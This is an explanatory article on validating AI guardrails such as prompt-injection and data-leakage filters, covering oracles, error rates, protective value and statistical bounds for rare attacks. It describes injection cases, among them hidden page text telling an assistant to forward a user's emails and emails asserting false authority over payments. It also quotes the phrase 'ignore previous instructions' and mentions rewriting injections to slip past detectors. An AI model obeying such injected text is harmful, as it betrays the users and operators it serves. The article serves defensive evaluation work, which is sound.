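# Validating AI guardrails without a ground-truth oracle

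## Guardrails and the test oracle problem

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and allows them, blocks them or escalates them to a person for review. Companies place guardrails around assistants that read email, browse the web and operate other software, because their models do not reliably distinguish an instruction they should follow from text that merely contains one.

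An injection filter is a guardrail that looks for instructions to the model that its operator or user did not authorise. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. The filter reads the page before the model does and should block it. A leakage filter looks for confidential information in the model's output before it is sent. If a shop's assistant drafts a reply about a late parcel and includes another customer's home address, the leakage filter should block the draft.

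*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents (language models that can call software tools) and the private information they disclose, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in the model's immediate input, such as a user message. In an indirect injection, they arrive later in external content, such as a document or a tool's response. An injected instruction can change which tool an agent picks and what values it passes to that tool, so a leakage filter that reads only replies will not detect a password sent in a web request.

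### How a guardrail reaches its verdict

The simplest guardrails are hand-written rules. A rule might block any incoming text that contains "ignore previous instructions", or any outgoing text that contains a string formatted like an access key. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), such checks can flag instruction-like content, unexpected encodings and data in the wrong format for its source. But they may reject an instruction in a familiar wording and pass the same instruction in different words.

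A trained classifier replaces the rules with a statistical model learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks any input that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Some classifiers use only the text. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses a language model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word of an input draws on each word of the instruction that governs the task.

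The third form is a second language model that the operator uses as a judge. *AgentWatcher* (2026) prompts its judge to treat any work beyond the assigned task as a sign of injection, and to report an injected instruction even when the main model ignored it and completed its task. Such a judge receives the task as well as the suspect text, so it has at least some of the information needed to reach the right answer.

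### Counting the errors

Any kind of guardrail can flag something harmless or miss something harmful. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 emails pass through an injection filter in one day.

| | Really an attack | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Filter allows | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the filter lets through, here 20 in 100, or 20%. Recall is the share it catches, 80%, so the two always add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, here 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is an attack, also 1% on this day. At this prevalence, fewer than half of the blocked emails are attacks, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. The same definitions apply to a leakage filter, with leaks in place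 of attacks.

Neither error rate means much alone, since a filter that allows everything has a false-positive rate of zero. In Jia and colleagues' tests of direct injections against coding assistants, Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2 blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed 99% of the attacks. DataSentinel, another trained detector, missed 43% of the attacks and blocked 66% of the harmless prompts. These figures depend on what counted as an attack. The direct injections were user prompts that contradicted a constraint in the operator's standing instructions, and a detector that has learned to spot phrases like "ignore all instructions" is unlikely to flag an ordinary request that happens to violate such a constraint.

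The tester can fill in the right-hand column of the table, 179 emails blocked and 9,821 allowed, just by running the filter. To split those totals between the other two columns, the tester needs to know which emails were attacks.

### The test oracle problem

In software engineering, a test oracle is a means of determining whether a program's output is correct. This definition comes from Howden, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who in a 2008 paper traced the term to a 1978 article by Howden. The 2008 paper also describes two kinds of oracle that can judge only some outputs. A necessity oracle can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that merges two sorted files has failed if the result is shorter than the two files combined, but a result of the correct length may still have garbled contents. A sufficiency oracle can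 confirm that some outputs are correct but cannot be used to judge the rest. When one of the two files is empty, for example, an output identical to the other file must be right.

In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker discussed what she called non-testable programs, including those people write because nobody knows the answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues recount Davis and Weyuker's remedy, the pseudo-oracle, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Other people independently write a second program for the same job, and the tester compares the two outputs.

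Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. A specified oracle judges behaviour against a formal specification (317 publications). A derived oracle takes its information from sources such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, a rival implementation, or known relations between several runs (245). An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that certain events, especially crashes, are nearly always faults (76). The remaining 56 publications cover cases with no automatic oracle, where a human has to inspect the outputs and the research tries to reduce that work. The survey also defines an ideal, the ground truth oracle, which always gives the right answer but is unavailable outside trivial cases. Real oracles are defined relative to this ideal. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is truly correct,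 and complete if it accepts everything that is truly correct.

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two mistakes that real oracles make: the tester believes that a program passed when it did something wrong, or that it failed when it behaved properly. With guardrails, these mistakes are easy to misattribute. If a labeller marks a harmless newsletter as an attack and the filter allows it, the tester records a miss by the filter, although the labeller made the mistake.

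An implicit oracle can detect a guardrail that crashes or returns no verdict, but not one that returns a wrong verdict in the proper format. Human labels can expose wrong verdicts. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, calls labelled data the most natural oracle but explains why it is not enough. Language models are so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures can be so sparse, that real confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs, and human labellers may disagree on the correct answer. If someone could write a specification, it would determine the correct verdict for any number of inputs.

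### Why guardrails have no specified oracle

A specified oracle for an injection filter would take a text and return the correct verdict. The obvious rule, that any outside text containing an instruction is an attack, sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns the advice "use active voice for clarity". This advice is an instruction from outside, but the user wants the assistant to follow it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that several benchmarks have adopted roughly this rule as their definition of an attack.

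The correct verdict depends on who wrote the text, who has the authority to instruct the model, and what the model would do with the text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a security tutorial on prompt injection, which quotes a line telling the reader's assistant to disregard its instructions and reveal a password. The author included the line to inform readers, and a model that resists injection will describe it without obeying it, so the filter should allow the page. If an attacker posts the same page word for word, hoping that some assistants will obey the quoted line, the identical text is part of an attack. Even the original tutorial is unsafe for a weak model that might obey the line. One tester could reasonably label the tutorial harmless because its author intends no harm, and another could label it dangerous because the assistant behind the filter would reveal the password.

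The second case is a genuine email from a supplier asking an assistant to bring a payment date forward by two weeks. An assistant that changes the date is doing its job if the user asked it to process suppliers' requests for new dates, but if the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail, it is obeying someone with no authority over the company's payments. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a developer tells a model to follow the steps in a document and those steps then carry the developer's authority. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) limits the authority a user can delegate to what the user's task and the governing policy allow, so permission to change dates does not cover a further line in the email asking for payment to a new bank account.

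Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, ran an experiment close to this case. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, about a supplier agreement ready for signature, the first email says that company rules have already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgments, and the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. For both emails, the right action depends on the user's request. The assistant should reply if the user asked it to confirm receipt, but not if the user asked for a summary.

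Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, which saw only the emails, could barely tell the members of a pair apart, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. (Here, AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random email claiming authority above a random neutral one, and guessing achieves 0.5.) These scores are limited evidence against text-only filters in general, because the clause that differs is in the text and a classifier trained on such clauses could presumably learn to spot them. But it could not learn from the email whether the claim is true. The company may have authorised those acknowledgments, in which case a filter that blocks every such claim would block legitimate business. This problem is central to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's informal impossibility argument, which holds that an attacker can always supply a false fact that would make the action proper if it were true.

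Several papers therefore define injection by authority rather than wording. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats injection as an unauthorised party getting an agent to exercise authority. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) classes outside content as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, even if it contains no command. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99, which is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false story about the damage would be an ordinary lie, because the buyer is the proper source for the buyer's own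 reasons.

Siu and colleagues try to write all this into a specification. In it, a verdict depends on factors including the user's request, everything the agent has done so far, its memory, the state of its surroundings, which sources have proved their identity, and who may access what. They then define functions that would together determine the verdict, such as one that identifies which input caused an action and where that input came from. But they offer these functions as theoretical requirements and accept that perfect versions may not exist, because the agent's reasons lie inside a neural network and an observer has to infer them.

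Unlike a guardrail in service, testers can invent the situation. Real emails don't state which source decides a matter, but Zhang and colleagues state it in every test case, so each case has a correct verdict by construction. Even so, two annotators who independently checked 111 draft cases agreed on the authority condition only 84.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two conditions. The team revised or discarded the doubtful cases and kept 90.

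Leakage filters have much the same problem. A specification can cover narrow cases, such as banning any string formatted like an access key. Beyond those, as Siu and colleagues point out, the same disclosure may be good customer service or a breach of privacy. The home address in the draft about the parcel must be kept from every customer except the one who lives there, but the filter cannot determine from the draft's text who will receive it.

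### Missing verdicts and missing frequencies

Even a tester who had the correct verdict on every text anyone might send would not know how often each kind of text will arrive. Barr and colleagues call the distribution of inputs that a system meets in operation its input profile, and they warn that machine-generated test data tend to follow a different one.

DataSentinel missed 43% of the direct injections against coding assistants in one benchmark, but none of the indirect ones, which arrived in tool responses. Although every test item had a label, the miss rate in service could be almost anything between those two figures, depending on the mix of attacks. If nine attacks in ten come through user prompts, it is about 39%, and if one in ten does, it is about 4%. An operator cannot learn from the labels which mix to expect, and attackers have some influence over it.

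It is also possible to have frequencies without verdicts. A company with a year of stored email knows how often suppliers wrote about payment dates that year, but may not know which of those emails were attacks. A guardrail's protective value (roughly, the harm it prevents minus the harm its false alarms cause) depends on both verdicts and frequencies, and a technique may supply only one of them.

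Three techniques from software engineering allow testing to continue when verdicts are missing or expensive, though none provides information about future traffic. Mutation testing puts deliberate faults into copies of a guardrail, or of the system around it, and counts how many faulty copies a set of tests detects. Metamorphic testing, which Terragni traces to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, checks whether the verdicts on related inputs are related as they should be, without requiring the correct verdict for each input. Differential testing gives the same input to two or more guardrails, or versions of one, and examines where they disagree. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) surveys a similar comparison of independent programs, called N-version testing.

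## What a guardrail's protective value is

A guardrail's protective value is the harm it prevents minus the harm its false alarms cause, compared with the same system running without it. The model, its tools, its users and the incoming attacks stay the same in the comparison. If the model would have ignored an attack, blocking that attack prevents no harm.

For an injection filter that blocks everything it flags, the protective value V over some period is

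V = A × (s − j) × H − B × f × C

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| A | number of attacks | 100 |
| s | chance that an attack succeeds without the filter | 5% |
| j | chance that an attack is both missed and successful | between 0% and 5% |
| H | average harm of a successful attack | left open |
| B | number of harmless items | 999,900 |
| f | false-positive rate | 1% |
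| C | average cost of a false alarm | left open |

The difference s − j is the chance that the filter stops an attack that would have worked. The formula assigns the same average harm to every successful attack. If some kinds of attack do far more damage than others, the operator has to calculate the first term separately for each kind and add the results.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant receives one million inputs in a month, and 100 of them are attacks. The filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the model would obey 5% of the attacks if nothing stopped them. (On the public web, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found injections on roughly eight pages in a million and measured obedience of up to 8%.)

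The filter blocks 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%.

Without the filter, five attacks would succeed. With it, ten attacks get past, and the number that succeed depends on how many of the five are among those ten. If the filter's misses are independent of which attacks the model would obey, the model obeys 5% of the ten, or 0.5 on average, so the filter averts an average of 4.5 successes. The filter averts none if it misses all five, and all five if it catches them all.

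No other arrangement can fall outside this range. Call the miss rate m, here 10%. An attack that is both missed and successful is a miss, so j cannot be larger than m. It is also a success, so j cannot be larger than s. In the other direction, the share of attacks that are missed, successful or both is m + s − j, and this cannot exceed 100%, so j is at least m + s − 1 and never below zero. The number of successes averted, A × (s − j), therefore lies between

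A × max(0, s − m) and A × min(s, 1 − m).

With m at 10% and s at 5%, these bounds are 0 and 5.

The lower bound is above zero only when the miss rate is smaller than the model's obedience rate, which here requires a recall above 95%. If the model obeyed 40% of attacks instead of 5%, the same filter would be guaranteed to block at least 30 of every 40 attacks that would otherwise succeed. Recall is therefore least informative about a filter when the model already resists most attacks. For leakage filters, s is 100%, because any leak in a draft happens unless something blocks it, so both bounds equal the filter's recall.

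Recall alone does not determine an injection filter's protective value, even if the tester knows it exactly. A filter with 90% recall could avert every attack that would have succeeded, or none of them. The 9,999 false alarms do the same harm in every case. Under independence, the filter is worth having only if a successful attack does more than about 2,200 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the filter averts nothing, its protective value is negative no matter how harmful the attacks are.

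### Whether the model obeys the attacks that the filter misses

Attacks that get past a filter may be more or less likely than other attacks to succeed against the model. Developers train both filters and models on familiar attacks such as "ignore previous instructions", so the model may also obey the unfamiliar attacks that a filter misses. But an attacker who scrambles a text to get it past the filter may also make it unintelligible to the model. Calculations often assume that the filter and the model fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) combines a model that refuses 60% of direct injections, an input classifier that stops 70% and an output filter that stops 50%, and multiplies their failure rates to get a 6% attack success rate. The book labels these figures illustrative and states that it assumes independence. That assumption is just as doubtful between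 stacked filters as between a filter and the model.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, placed 210 injected instructions in emails and tables and asked two small open models to summarise the documents. The models obeyed 41% and 43% of the instructions. Biswas then separated the instructions each of three detectors caught from those it missed. For the two larger detectors, the models obeyed 38–44% of the missed instructions and 37–46% of the caught ones, with overlapping error margins.

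Biswas concludes that the detectors offer no selective protection, since they block attacks that would succeed and attacks that would fail at the same rate. Equal rates are also expected if detection is independent of whether an attack works, and in that case a detector still prevents a share of successful attacks equal to its recall. The problem with these detectors was low recall. They missed 68% and 56% of the instructions, and let through a similar share of the ones that worked (53–68%, depending on the detector and the model).

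*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) has figures that allow a rougher check. Its guardrails look for harmful requests from users rather than injections, but the arithmetic is the same. One guardrail blocked 28–30% of disguised requests. It reduced attack success by 9, 14, 16 and 20 percentage points across four combinations of model and disguise. Under independence, the reductions would have been 16, 12, 17 and 15 points respectively. Each test had only 100 requests, so chance could easily account for the differences.

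So independence may be a fair approximation for a fixed collection of attacks, but it is a much worse one for an attacker who can experiment. In Biswas's tests, instructions to replace words with emoji worked every time on both models, while several other kinds worked less than half the time. Biswas also built a program that rewrote injections as innocuous prose. This pushed the detectors' miss rates close to 100%, and some of the rewritten attacks still worked on the models. An attacker who keeps only the rewrites that pass the filter and fool the model is selecting for the attacks counted in j, which moves the filter towards its lower bound.

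### Figures that people mistake for protective value

Recall can change drastically depending on which attacks are in the test set. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then varied the attacks without changing the threshold. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules) but 69% of instructions inside documents, such as instructions to answer in emoji. The false positive rate also changed with the type of text. At its 1% threshold, a detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables.

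Recall on live traffic (90% in the worked example) depends on the mix of attacks that arrive. If an operator could measure it, that would remove the uncertainty about the test set, but the operator would still not know how many of the five successes the filter prevented.

Worst-case recall is a guardrail's recall on the available attack it handles worst. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to a text-only guardrail, which blocked all of them. When they sent the same words as images, it blocked none. It blocked no harmless images either, because it never receives images. Its recall is therefore zero against an attacker who knows this. That figure is the right one for planning against well-informed attackers, but it may be far too low for others, and it doesn't account for how the model would respond to the request.

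The success rate of the whole system under attack includes the model, but it counts the model's refusals as the guardrail's. In another test, with harmful requests sent as images, a system with an image-reading guardrail refused 100 out of 100, and a system with a text-only guardrail refused 91. The two totals are similar, but the image-reading guardrail blocked 99 requests itself, while the text-only guardrail blocked none and all 91 refusals came from the model.

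A guardrail's protective value also depends on the model behind it, so counting blocks does not measure it. The image-reading guardrail reduced attack success by 6 percentage points with one model, from 6% to zero, and by 58 points with another, from 60% to 2%. The difference comes from how often each model answered the requests without the guardrail.

VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 test results for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a more extreme case. In a constrained coding environment, an injection attack failed 200 times out of 200 without safeguards, so a filter would have had no successful attacks to prevent. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

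If an attacker needs only one success, the operator should count successful campaigns rather than successful attempts. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 0.5%, as in the independent case of the example. If attempts are independent, a campaign of 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success without the filter and a 39% chance with it. The filter therefore reduces the chance of success by 90% per attempt but only 60% per campaign.

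### Comparing the system with and without the filter

The direct way to estimate the first term of the formula is to run the same attacks with and without the guardrail. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports this comparison for jailbreaks. Without any safeguard, 74% of attempts in its strongest attack class succeeded, with an error margin from 69% to 79%. A guard model, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, reduced the success rate to 3%. With five of the six other safeguards, the rate stayed within the original margin.

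The sixth safeguard, which alters prompts and combines the results, reduced the attack success rate only to 65%. Comparing the same 300 attempts with and without it still established that the effect was real, since 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. The experiment also ran into the oracle problem, because deciding whether an attack succeeded is itself a judgement. The automatic grader declined to judge some outputs, and counting those as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points.

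Small samples can make a comparison nearly useless. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a defensive instruction in a small model's prompt. This is not a guardrail in the sense used here, but the same statistics apply. Attacks succeeded 20 times out of 144 without the instruction and 18 times out of 144 with it. By a rough calculation, this result is consistent both with the instruction preventing more than half of the successful attacks and with it preventing none.

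A filter that only blocks or allows can be tested with less work. Its verdict does not depend on what the model does, so the tester can give each attack to the unprotected model and the filter separately, then count the attacks that the model obeys and the filter misses. This estimates j directly, as Biswas did, but only for the attacks in the tester's collection. If the model obeys 5% of them, 100 attacks yield about five successful ones. With live traffic, the tester would first have to find the 100 attacks among a million inputs.

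The test must also give the filter the same text it would receive in deployment. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues gave a guardrail the plain request behind each disguised attack, which no deployed filter would receive, it blocked 98 out of 100, compared with 28 to 30 for the disguised versions. This made its apparent benefit roughly three to six times larger. They found that several published testing programs store the two versions side by side, which makes it easy to test the filter on the wrong one, but they found no published result inflated by this error.

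### Why the false-positive rate matters so much when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If r is recall, precision equals A × r divided by (A × r + B × f). When attacks are rare, false alarms make up almost all of the denominator, so precision is close to (A ÷ B) × (r ÷ f).

In the worked example, precision is 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 1.0%, because there are only ten more attacks to catch. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.3% and spare the operator 9,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their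 performance.

Precision therefore depends on both the detector and its traffic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets where most items were positive, but was 18.3% on a third where about a tenth were. With the third dataset's prevalence, the formula predicted 17.7%.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms were real at an attack prevalence of 2%, and 0.4% would be at a prevalence of 0.1%. This share, the detector's precision, also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. At 2% prevalence, it was 11.7% if all the harmless items were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were chosen to be difficult.

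For this reason, researchers increasingly set a strict false-positive limit and report recall at that limit. *PromptShield* (2025) reported that Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks while blocking about 3% of harmless use, and called it doubtful that any provider would deploy such a detector. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used a limit of 1%. Their best detector on familiar data caught about 74% of attacks, and the best on their main unfamiliar set, which contained harmful requests, caught 46%. When the harmless prompts contained suspicious wording, an off-the-shelf scanner caught none of the injections at that limit. The 74% figure is uncertain because the familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit allowed no false positives.

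Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high if an agent reads many outputs per task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests filters that read every tool output an agent receives, and counts the tasks in which at least one harmless output sets off an alarm. An agent that reads 20 outputs per task, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, would be interrupted in 18% of its harmless tasks. The paper also notes that it chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless data on which it then measured recall. This makes the detectors look better than they would in use, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

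Showing that a filter stays below a much stricter limit takes a lot of harmless data. If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless items, the tester can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ n, so a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 items with no false alarms. The items must also resemble the operator's own traffic. The detectors that Shire and Kim (2026) trained in *PIDS-Bench* were almost perfect on ordinary test data, but one blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security topics from public sources. A security company's assistant would probably get such prompts far more often than a bank's general assistant.

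How many false alarms are acceptable depends on C and H. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that a phone call to confirm a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Checking only such high-value decisions can also raise the prevalence of attacks among the items the guardrail examines. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave its misuse classifiers a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity, knowing that they would block some harmless uses. In the formula's terms, H had increased, which justified accepting more false alarms.

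Sending alarms to a person instead of blocking automatically reduces the harm from each false alarm, but the reviewer in the worked example would see about 111 false alarms for every real one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A reviewer who gets used to approving everything will let through some of the attacks the filter caught.

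### Deterrence and false confidence

The formula assumes that the same attacks arrive with and without the filter, which may be false because attackers can respond to it. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* analyses a firm facing hackers who have their own benefits and costs. The firm gains from a detector only if the detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on those benefits and costs. The paper attributes this gain to deterrence, not to better detection in itself. Below the critical value, the detector sustains hackers and leaves the firm worse off.

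Suppose the filter in the worked example misses every attack the model would obey, but discourages 40 of the 100 attackers from trying. If those 40 are typical, the filter prevents two successful attacks, while the formula gives zero. But deterrence is probably weaker for prompt injection than for break-ins, because hiding an instruction on a web page takes little effort and the attacker seldom suffers when a filter blocks it. Attackers who learn about a filter may also replace crude attacks with subtler ones that the model is more likely to obey, so the filter could increase the number of successful attacks.

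Operators also change their behavior in response to filters. Suppose the operator in the example trusts the filter enough to drop a rule that a person must confirm every payment, and half of the attacks that get past the filter now succeed. Ten attacks get past, so five succeed, the same number as with the rule and no filter. The operator also has 9,999 false alarms to deal with.

A detector's scores can encourage this kind of trust. In Biswas's tests, attacks that the detectors missed had an average estimated attack probability of 1% or less, and an application might treat such a low score as strong evidence of safety. The scores were low partly because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and any missed attack had to score below its detector's threshold. Still, an operator cannot find the misses by reviewing borderline scores.

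An operator who credits the guardrail with the model's refusals faces a further risk when changing models. In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, harmful requests sent as images succeeded only 4% of the time against a system with a text-only guardrail, so an operator might reasonably have thought the guardrail was working. With a different model behind the same guardrail, about 60% succeeded.

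## Three ways the threat distribution can be unknown

The threat distribution is how often each kind of attack will occur where a guardrail operates. An operator may not know it because attackers have stable habits that nobody has sampled, their habits change after the test, or they choose their attacks in response to the guardrail. If habits are stable, a random sample of attacks gives a reliable upper bound on the miss rate. The bound becomes looser as habits change, and it does not hold when attackers adapt to the guardrail.

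### A stable distribution that nobody has sampled

The earlier figure of eight injected pages in a million comes from a survey that Khodayari and colleagues published in April 2026. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known injection phrasings, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Adding matches from two search engines that index internet-connected servers brought the total to 31,206 candidates.

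Many of the candidates were tutorials, documentation or news articles about injection. The team confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system, 12,075 of them from the 1.2 billion URLs. About half of the confirmed cases were in HTTP headers, which are technical fields that a server sends with a page. The team counted every match in the headers as genuine and reviewed the other matches partly by hand.

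The confirmed injections were repetitive. The team grouped near-identical wordings into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases. Only 13 injections were meant to extract data, while about 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material.

The team then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injections in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that read the pages as plain text.

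These figures cover only injections that contain one of the 3,963 phrasings. The search was in effect a rule-based injection filter with an unknown miss rate. The paper describes its counts as a lower bound and lists disguised, non-English and previously unseen wordings among those the search may have missed. A guardrail that blocked the same 3,963 phrasings would have 100% recall on this collection, whatever its recall on the web as a whole. The survey also found that 99% of injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but this figure is hard to interpret because so many of the phrasings used in the search are themselves attempts to do so.

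Someone could estimate what the search missed by reading a random sample of pages that contain none of the phrasings. A short calculation gives the number of pages needed, and the same calculation applies to guardrails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a filter misses a share m of attacks, and a tester gives it n attacks drawn independently from the threat distribution. The chance that the filter catches all of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 attacks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the miss rate is higher, the filter is even less likely to catch all 300. A tester who sees no misses in 300 attacks can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%.

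For other sample sizes, the limit is the miss rate at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier requirement of 30,000 harmless items to show a false-positive rate below 0.01% comes from this rule. For a 1% limit, Kaur (2026) gives the exact number of trials as 299 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975 as a way to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered.

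If someone read 300 random pages that the web survey's search had passed over and found no injections, the rule would put the upper limit on their prevalence at 1%. That would still allow 12 million injected pages among 1.2 billion, more than a thousand times as many as the survey found. Lowering the limit to the survey's own rate of eight in a million would require reading about 370,000 pages and finding no injections.

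The rule is more useful for a guardrail's miss rate, because every item in the sample is an attack. In the last section's example, the model obeyed 5% of attacks, so a miss rate of at most 1% would guarantee that the filter stops at least four in five of the attacks that would have worked. If the model obeyed only 1.6%, as in the web survey, the same miss rate would guarantee stopping only a little over a third of them.

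A clean result only puts an upper limit on the miss rate, so it is a poor basis for comparing two systems. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, examined a model before and after training intended to make it write more secure code. In one task, 2,000 attempts by each version typically contained no failures, so they did not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had. Kaur makes a similar calculation for a test of 520 prompts. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts is 77% as likely to pass without a failure as one that fails on 0.05%, so a clean result does little to distinguish them.

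The tester must also be able to recognise a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from its absence. If a reviewer notices only half of the leaks that a leakage filter lets through, finding no misses in a test of 300 leaks bounds the miss rate at 2% rather than 1%.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

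A tester may also want to know what fraction of future attacks will be of kinds that the test did not include. The Good–Turing estimate of this fraction is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the test sample, divided by the sample size. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose a tester draws 200 attacks and sorts them into 12 kinds, four of which appear only once. By this estimate, about 2% of future attacks (4 ÷ 200) will be of kinds missing from the sample. If the filter catches every kind in the sample and misses every other kind, its miss rate will be about 2%.

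This works because we can treat each of the 200 attacks as the new one and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. It does for 196 attacks, but not for the four that are the only ones of their kind. So 2% of the attacks would have been new to a tester who had seen the other 199, and the next attack should be new about as often.

The estimate is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) call it a conservative upper bound in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They simulated software with 20 equally common defects. In samples of 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen share averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of the samples, so a tester who used it as an upper limit would have been wrong nearly half the time.

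In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a limit that does hold with a chosen level of confidence. It remains valid even if the tester checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. Ordinary confidence limits don't remain valid under this procedure, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. The method also lets a tester count a failure as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it, which would suit a guardrail whose developers keep adding rules. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from kinds with no test examples to kinds with too few.

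The estimated unseen share depends on what the tester counts as one draw and as one kind. In the web survey, 144 templates appeared only once among the 15,387 injections, which gives an unseen share of 0.9%. But one site owner can copy an injection onto a thousand pages, so hosts may be better units than injections. The survey found injections on 2,042 hosts, and at this rate every 100 more hosts would bring at least seven new templates. If the tester instead sorts the injections by purpose, the smallest of the six categories contains 13 injections. No category appears only once, so the estimated share of unseen purposes is zero.

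### The assumption behind both methods

The rule of three and the basic Good–Turing estimate assume that test items are independent draws from a fixed distribution of the attacks the guardrail will face. Few collections of attacks meet this condition. If a tester writes 300 rewordings of ten attacks, and the filter tends to catch or miss all versions of an attack together, the effective sample size is closer to ten. Even if the filter catches all of ten independent attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. Attacks that an operator collects from the filter's own alarms are even less useful for estimating the miss rate, because the filter caught all of them by definition.

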